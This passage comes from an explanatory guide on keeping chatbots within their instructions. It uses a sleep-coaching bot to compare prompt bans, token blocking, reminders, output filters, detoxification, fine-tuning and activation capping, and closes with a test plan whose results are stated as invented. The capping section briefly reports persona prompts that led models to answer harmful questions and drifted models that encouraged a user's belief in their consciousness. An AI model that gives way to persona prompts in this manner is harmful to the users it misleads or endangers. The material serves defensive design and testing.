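| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Blocking a fixed list of tokens | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Checking each word as it appears | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |

Banning words in the prompt worked much better than Rana's results might suggest. Gemma used at least one forbidden word, exactly as written on the card, in 52.1% of descriptions without a ban and 2.6% with one. For gpt-oss-20b, the share fell from 55.2% to 16.0% without reasoning and from 45.9% to 1.0% with it. The ban most likely worked better here because a description of Paris can mention the Seine or the Eiffel Tower, but there is no good one-word alternative to "Paris" when naming the capital of France.

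People also broke the rules. When they described a word without preparation, 82.1% of their descriptions avoided the forbidden words and their relatives, compared with 97.5% when they had time to think. These figures come from only 39 and 40 descriptions, and the two groups used different cards.

Reasoning plausibly helps, since a model that plans its description can check the list before writing the final version. But Candussio and colleagues also added a repetition penalty, only in the reasoning runs, to stop the model from getting stuck in loops. This penalty makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. In common software, it also applies to tokens in the prompt, which here included the forbidden words. If it worked that way in this experiment, part of the improvement from 72.2% to 97.4% came from the penalty.

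### What happens when software blocks the words

The simpler blocking method prepares its list of tokens before the model starts. It finds the stem of every forbidden word, then blocks every token that overlaps with the start of a stem by setting its probability to zero for the whole description. This kept both models from using any forbidden or related words, but it also blocked many harmless ones. One card's target was "accipicchia", an Italian exclamation of surprise, and its forbidden phrases included "per la miseria". The method blocked every token that overlapped with "per" and "la", the common words for "for" and "the". That removed 2,171 tokens, compared with an average of 469 per card.

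The other method lets the model write freely and checks each completed word. If the word is forbidden, the software goes back to the word's first token, blocks that token at that position, and has the model continue from there. This leaves the tokens "per" and "la" available for ordinary use. Going back takes extra computation, and gpt-oss-20b still produced a few forbidden or related words.

Almost all the remaining failures under blocking occurred because the models gave away the target word, which the prompt had never told them to avoid. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b did this in 3.1% of descriptions when the ban was only in the prompt and in 17.5% when the forbidden words were blocked. These failures are also why blocking scored lower than the prompt ban for gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, even though the fixed list let no forbidden words through.

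A sleep-coaching chatbot could fail in the same way. If software blocks "lazy" after "you're just", the model must still finish the sentence, and the next most likely word could be "useless".

Candussio and colleagues also asked people to guess the target words from the models' descriptions. People guessed correctly 38% of the time when software had blocked the forbidden words and 23% of the time when the prompt had banned them. The researchers suggest that an instruction makes models overly cautious and vague, while blocking leads them to paraphrase precisely. The test involved eight people and 80 cards, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

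Blocking words caused about 6% of the descriptions to switch into another language, which almost never counts as breaking a rule about Italian words. Gemma, unable to use the most obvious words, described semolina as a small drop of salty liquid, like a tear. The people in the study did much better when they described words for each other, guessing 85% to 95% of them correctly.

The researchers tried a third method on Gemma that kept the forbidden words out of the prompt. They found patterns in the network's activity that corresponded to those words and pushed the activity away from them. Only 55.7% of the descriptions obeyed the rules, and people who read a subset of the descriptions found that 45% of them switched language. Leaving the forbidden words out of the prompt therefore didn't help here, although the poor result may be due to this way of pushing the activity.

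### How to word a ban

Common advice for writing prompts is to tell the model what to do instead of what to avoid. Rana similarly recommends three alternatives to naming a forbidden word. A designer can ban a whole category ("do not mention any cities"), ask for something else ("use only general geographic terms"), or describe the word indirectly. Rana didn't test any of them, and expects them to help only where naming the word had made the model more likely to use it.

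A sleep coach's prompt can avoid using the banned word "lazy" by naming a category to avoid or by saying what to do instead, and both are more useful than a roundabout description of the word. "Don't criticise the user's character" also covers "idle" and "no willpower", though it leaves open what counts as criticism. "When someone has slept late, ask what time they went to bed" gives the model something else to write when an insult is most likely.

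However, positively worded instructions don't always work. In *Developing Effective Educational Chatbots with ChatGPT prompts*, ChatGPT still wrote essays even though its prompts included instructions to use a conversational style and not to write essays.

Neither Rana nor Candussio and colleagues put example dialogues in the prompt, and both tested single replies, so their results don't show whether examples strengthen a ban or how long a ban lasts in a conversation. But Rana's formula suggests how examples could help. A ban fails less often when the word was unlikely to begin with. Examples of a kind coach could lower P₀ by making "lazy" an unnatural word for that speaker. In the formula, lowering P₀ from 0.95 to 0.1 reduces the failure rate from about 42% to about 6%. The formula comes from comparing different prompts, though, and changing the examples in one prompt may have a smaller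 effect.

For the same reason, a designer should look for anything in the prompt that makes the banned word more natural. If a coaching chatbot's instructions describe its users as people who lack discipline, it will be more likely to say "lazy" in every reply, even if the next line forbids the word. The users in the example dialogues shouldn't call themselves lazy either, at least not in all of them, because that puts the word in the context just as naming it in a ban does. A user can instead write something like "I slept through three alarms", which creates an occasion for the insult without including the word.

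The designer can then test whether a ban that names the word is worth keeping by sending the same difficult messages many times, with and without the ban, and counting the replies that contain the word. If the counts are about equal, the ban isn't helping and may as well be removed, since every extra line can affect the rest of the chatbot's behaviour. If the word is still common with the ban in place, firmer wording probably won't be enough, and the designer needs software that checks each reply before the user sees it.

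## What works where the prompt falls short?

Designers who use a commercial assistant can remind the model of its role throughout the conversation, check each reply before the user sees it, and use ordinary software for anything that must never vary. Changing the model itself can work better, but usually requires access to its weights or internal activity. None of these measures fully solves the problem, and several of the best results come from small, old models or from tests that used the same classifier as the method being tested.

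### Reminding the model of its role

Repeating the instructions late in a conversation puts them among the most recent text the model reads. Leins and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In each conversation, the model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, over 28 turns (14 per speaker). After every four turns, four models rated how strongly the latest messages showed 18 symptoms, for a total score of 0 to 54.

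| What the software added | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Cut in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two-sentence reminder, on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder, after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona description, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona description, after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
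| New instruction about the behaviour that had drifted | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The scheduled reminders came after turns 8, 16 and 24. Sending reminders only when the software detected signs of drift gave no reliable advantage, and it typically took four or five reminders instead of three. A designer can therefore use a fixed schedule and skip the monitoring. Repeating the whole description worked somewhat better overall than a short reminder, but the difference was not statistically significant when the strong and moderate versions of the persona were tested separately.

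For the last method in the table, a separate model received the persona, the latest four messages and the change in each symptom's rating since turn 4. It then wrote two to four sentences on which behaviour the student should show more or less of. The 87% makes this method look better than it was, because it covers only the decline after turn 8. The student had lost roughly 6 of its nearly 8 points by then, so reminders should probably start earlier. This method also had an advantage over the others because the model writing the instructions received the kind of ratings that determined the final score.

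The effect of the reminders faded quickly. Under the scheduled methods, the score hardly changed over four turns with a reminder, but fell by about 5 points over four turns without one. Part of this difference comes from the steep early decline, before any reminders. The software also removed each reminder after one reply, which conflicts with Anthropic's advice to keep conversations append-only. Leins and colleagues did not test leaving the reminders in.

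Ding and colleagues placed their reminder, an example dialogue of about 78 tokens, after the long coding session. One user message told the model that it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, another showed it how to answer with a single computer command, and a scripted acknowledgement followed each. The reminder brought nearly all the models close to the top score for assistant-like style, and its effect did not detectably fade over the stretches tested.

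But the main test consisted of questions about the models' preferences, right after the reminder had stated that they had none. The reminder raised compliance with other strict formats, which it had not demonstrated, by 8.1 percentage points, and a similar exchange that didn't mention the persona worked as well. Perhaps any short, orderly exchange interrupts the style of the preceding text. For a sleep coach, it would be easy to try inserting, every few turns, a sample exchange in which the coach asks one short question.

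### Supplying a rule only when it applies

Most of the rules in a fifty-rule prompt are irrelevant at any given moment. *Dialguide* (Gupta, Liu and colleagues, 2022) kept the rules outside the prompt, in if-then form. A sleep-coaching chatbot might have the rule "If the user blames themselves for sleeping late, ask what time they went to bed." Before the model replies, software looks for rules whose conditions fit the conversation and gives the model one of them.

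People rated 100 replies to unsafe or offensive messages from each version of a small dialogue model:

| Version | Safe | Coherent and sensible |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no rule | 83.0% | 68.3% |
| Original model, with a rule | 89.3% | 65.0% |
| Trained on safe replies, no rule | 92.3% | 86.3% |
| Trained to follow rules, with a rule | 93.0% | 87.7% |

A rule made the original model safer but added almost nothing to the safety of a model trained on suitable replies. After training, the rule mainly helped control which safe reply the user got. According to a classifier, 96.3% of replies from the trained model with the rule followed it, compared with 47.0% from the trained model without it.

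These safety results are a best case, because people had written the rules for the test conversations. Finding the right rule is harder. The best search method ranked 78% of the relevant rules in its top three out of ten candidates per conversation. In ordinary chat, the share of coherent and sensible replies fell from 94.0% to 90.3% when the model had to use rules found by software. Gupta, Liu and colleagues warn that rules with several conditions may be too complex for the system.

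### Checking the reply before the user sees it

Software can score a finished reply and, if the score is bad, discard it and have the model write another. The rejected reply never enters the context, so it can't lead the model to write similar replies later, as an insult could even if the chatbot apologised for it.

Suppose a share p of drafts are bad, the filter misses a share m of the bad ones, and it wrongly rejects a share f of the good ones. If the model keeps drafting until a reply passes, the share of bad replies among those the user sees is

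pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If 5% of drafts are bad, and the filter misses 20% of the bad drafts and rejects 2% of the good ones, about 1.1% of the replies shown are bad. If the conversation has turned nasty and half the drafts are bad, the figure is 17%. This calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent from one draft to the next, but in practice it may miss the same sly insult every time.

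Choosing among candidate replies also helps less when the candidates are similar. Adolphs and colleagues report that using a classifier to choose the best of several BlenderBot replies raised the share of safe replies to toxic messages from 59.4% to only 74.6%. The candidates came from beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and often produces near-copies. If every candidate agrees with an insult, the classifier has no safe reply to choose.

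A filter can also enforce rules unrelated to toxicity. In DialGuide, a model trained to judge whether a reply followed a given rule was right 90.8% of the time, and 89.2% of the time when the test included replies that people had edited slightly to break the rule. A sleep-coaching chatbot could use such a model to catch criticism of the user's character, which a search for "lazy" would often miss.

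False alarms are the main drawback of filtering replies. OpenAI forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol. Over that many turns, a filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of all other replies would stop about eight bad replies and 1,000 harmless ones. Often a false alarm would only cause a short delay while the model writes another draft. But a filter that reacts to the word "gay" may reject draft after draft when a gay user is talking about his relationship.

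Classifiers make these errors more often for some dialects than for others, partly because of the labels they learn from. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect made them less likely to call it offensive.

Relaxing the threshold may not fix this. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety checks in image generators, found that one filter flagged harmless prompts in African American Vernacular English while another missed harmful content phrased in it. The audit covered image prompts, but a chatbot that screens users' messages could have both problems.

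A designer should also check what a filter counts as unsafe. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined sentences that had passed a whole set of filters for training text. Qwen3Guard, a modern guard model, still flagged some of them as unsafe, and 22.8% of those flags were for "politically sensitive topics". The designer of a sleep-coaching chatbot has little reason to block a reply because the user is losing sleep over an election.

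### Adjusting the input until the output improves

Test-time detoxification changes what the model reads, without changing its weights. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, make small random changes to the numbers that represent each token, have the model complete the text after each change, and score the completions for toxicity. From the results they estimate the direction in which toxicity rises fastest:

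g = average over i of [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] · Uᵢ

Here X is the input as numbers, Uᵢ is a random change, μ sets the size of that change, and Φ is the toxicity score of the resulting completion. The software moves X slightly against g and repeats this until the score is below 0.5. The changes are so small that the numbers still convert back into the original words.

The table shows some results for GPT-2 Large on 1,199 of the hardest openings from Gehman's collection, with three 20-token completions per opening. RAD, a rival method, uses a trained scorer to favour less toxic tokens as the model generates text. Lower numbers are better throughout.

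| Method | Openings with a toxic completion | Average of the worst scores | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 0.59 | 4.13 |
| RAD, mild setting | 12.0% | 0.21 | 5.50 |
| RAD, strong setting | 4.6% | 0.13 | 7.21 |
| Test-time detoxification | 0.3% | 0.16 | 5.53 |

The 0.3% is remarkable, but the method and the test use the same Perspective API threshold. The method stops as soon as the score falls below 0.5, and the test counts a completion as toxic if it scores above 0.5. RAD's strong setting did better on the average of the worst scores, though its text was less fluent. Saglam and Kalogerias also scored the outputs with Detoxify, a different classifier, and their method still had lower toxicity at similar perplexity.

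The process takes up to about nine seconds, compared with about one second for RAD. It also needs direct access to the numbers that represent the prompt, but commercial services normally accept only text. The tests used base models, and a chatbot's reply is usually much longer than 20 tokens. For most designers, rejecting a bad draft and asking for another is more practical.

### Training on good and bad replies

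Fine-tuning trains the chatbot further on examples of how it should reply, and its effect doesn't depend on keeping those examples in the context. In DialGuide, training on safe replies raised the small model's share of safe replies from 83.0% to 92.3%, with no rule in the prompt.

Developers can also train a model to avoid bad replies by using examples of them. Adolphs and colleagues compared several methods on BlenderBot's answers to toxic messages. Their own method made 94.5% to 99.9% of replies safe, compared with 86.7% for an older method that lowers the probability of each unwanted token. Both produced far more safe replies than choosing among finished candidates did, probably because training changes which candidates the model produces.

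The same method also improved consistency. A classifier rated 79.3% of BlenderBot's replies as free of contradictions before this training and 96.5% after it. This is encouraging for a chatbot that must stay consistent with its own earlier advice, but the test measured contradictions in single replies and did not check whether the chatbot kept to a role through a long conversation.

Training against bad replies requires collecting examples of them, and users who rate replies may give false feedback on purpose. Adolphs and colleagues also found that removing one fault sometimes made the model worse at ordinary conversation. The people or models judging the replies can pass on their biases too. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research finding that reward models, which score replies during preference training, were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language and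 often preferred other texts. Training against replies judged "bad" could therefore teach a chatbot to avoid a dialect as well as insults.

A trained habit is also slower to change than a prompt. If the designer decides that the coach should stop opening with "Thanks for checking in", they can delete the phrase from the prompt in a minute, but training the habit out of the model requires more training and a new round of tests.

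### Capping the model's internal activity

Lu and colleagues reduced drift by limiting how far a model's activity can move from the assistant end of their axis. At chosen layers, for every token, they applied

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

where h is the activity, v is the direction of the axis with length one, and τ is the lowest position they allow. If τ is 5 and the activity is at position 3, the formula moves it to 5. At position 6, the formula does nothing. Unlike a constant push towards the assistant, the cap acts only when the model has moved too far.

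They set τ so that a quarter of the positions in a large sample of role-play and ordinary replies fell below it. This value was close to the default assistant's average. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% across 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question. It did not lower scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. But persona prompts like these had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time in the earlier tests, so if the starting rate here was similar, about 26% to 36% would still have worked with capping.

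The researchers chose these settings from many using the same kinds of scores they then reported, so the trade-off may be a little worse on new tests. When they replayed troubling conversations with the cap, Qwen stopped encouraging one user's belief that it was conscious, and Llama identified another user's suicidal messages as signs of serious distress.

Capping requires access to the model's internal activity at every token, so a designer can use it with an open model but not through an ordinary commercial service. It also keeps the model close to the default assistant, which suits a calm sleep coach, who is probably similar already. A coach meant to talk like a pirate could lose some of that manner, although Qwen still accepted the role of an information broker under the cap and merely steered the user towards legal alternatives.

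### Taking some decisions away from the model

A session limit, such as the five questions Microsoft allowed in Bing Chat, ends the conversation before drift becomes severe. The limit would have to be very short to prevent the kind of drift that Leins and colleagues measured. Without reminders, their student had lost roughly 8 of the 20 points it would eventually lose by turn 8, when it had written only four messages. Carrying a summary into the next session may also carry over some of the drift, since Ding and colleagues found that summaries of coding sessions did not reliably restore the models' usual style.

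Scripts are more useful for parts of the conversation that must not vary. The software can write the greeting, track which facts it still has to collect, and display an emergency number with wording a doctor has approved. Wei's chatbots often missed the last item on their list, but a script can always ask the final question if the user stays long enough.

A chatbot can combine scripted and generated text. In *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models*, Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues (2023) built an interviewer that took its main questions from a fixed list and used a language model to write the follow-ups. It could also summarise the conversation and let the participant correct the summary. They tested three chatbots on 399 people, two that used language models and one with only scripted questions. The answers did well on standard measures such as clarity and relevance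 but rarely contained participants' specific motives or examples from their own lives, so generated follow-ups don't guarantee a deeper conversation.

A scripted reply can't adapt to what the user has just said. Suppose a user opens with "My father died on Sunday and I haven't slept since", and the coach replies "Thanks for checking in! What time did you go to bed?" The designer approved that line, but it is an awful reply to this user. Nobody can write a suitable line for every situation, which is why older rule-based chatbots seemed rigid. It makes sense to script a few fixed points and let the software skip them when they don't fit.

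Some conversations should go to a person. The chatbot shouldn't be the only one to decide which, because a chatbot that has drifted may miss signs that a user needs help, as Llama did with a simulated user in distress. A separate program can read the user's messages and alert staff. It will also make mistakes, and staff have to be available when users need them, which for a sleep coach will often be in the middle of the night. If nobody is on duty, a scripted message with the local emergency number is much better than a promise that someone will reply soon.

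### A test plan for the sleep coach

The designer should write down what counts as a failure before running any tests. For the sleep coach, the rules could be:

- No reply calls the user lazy or criticises their character. "You're not lazy" is allowed.
- The first reply contains "Thanks for checking in", and no later reply does.
- No reply asks more than one question.

Next, the designer has a language model play 300 ordinary users and 300 hostile ones, each with a different opening message and background. Some ordinary users have a new baby or change the subject to films. Some hostile users insult the coach, and others call themselves lazy and demand that the coach agree. The coach writes ten replies in each conversation.

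The coach talks with all 600 users twice, once with instructions alone and once with the same instructions plus three example dialogues. The examples should run for several turns and include a difficult moment. Everything else stays the same, including the model version, the sampling settings and any filters. That makes 1,200 conversations and 12,000 replies.

Software can count exact phrases and question marks. People should read a sample of the replies, including some that passed the software's checks, to look for insults such as "you just can't be bothered". A language model can judge the rest if its verdicts match those of the human readers. That match needs checking, because Cuevas and colleagues found that language models' ratings of interview answers agreed poorly with people's.

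The main results should count conversations, not individual replies, because bad replies tend to cluster and those from the same conversation are not independent tests. The invented results below include 95% intervals, which show the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each count.

| Result, out of 300 conversations | Instructions alone | Instructions plus examples |
|---|---|---|
| Insult, hostile users | 24, or 8.0% (5.4% to 11.6%) | 12, or 4.0% (2.3% to 6.9%) |
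| Insult, ordinary users | 3, or 1.0% (0.3% to 2.9%) | 0, or 0% (up to 1.0%) |
| Greeting used correctly, ordinary users | 210, or 70.0% (64.6% to 74.9%) | 288, or 96.0% (93.1% to 97.7%) |

The examples clearly improved the greeting. They probably also reduced insults in conversations with hostile users. The intervals for the two insult rates overlap, but the interval for the difference between the rates runs from about 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the true benefit could be tiny or twice what the test found. With ordinary users, the difference between 3 failures and 0 is too small to show whether the examples helped.

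Zero failures doesn't mean a zero rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 independent conversations without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

A coach that insults one user in a hundred would get through 300 test conversations without an insult about one time in twenty. At 10,000 conversations a month, it would insult about 100 users. Dividing 3 by the number of clean conversations gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean conversations. A single failure in 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

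The calculation holds only if the conversations are independent and resemble real use. Running ten openings thirty times each mostly shows how the coach handles ten situations. Simulated users may also be politer or more persistent than real ones, so the designer should keep counting failures after release. After the designer changes the prompt in response to a failure, the next test needs new openings because the prompt has been fitted to the old ones.
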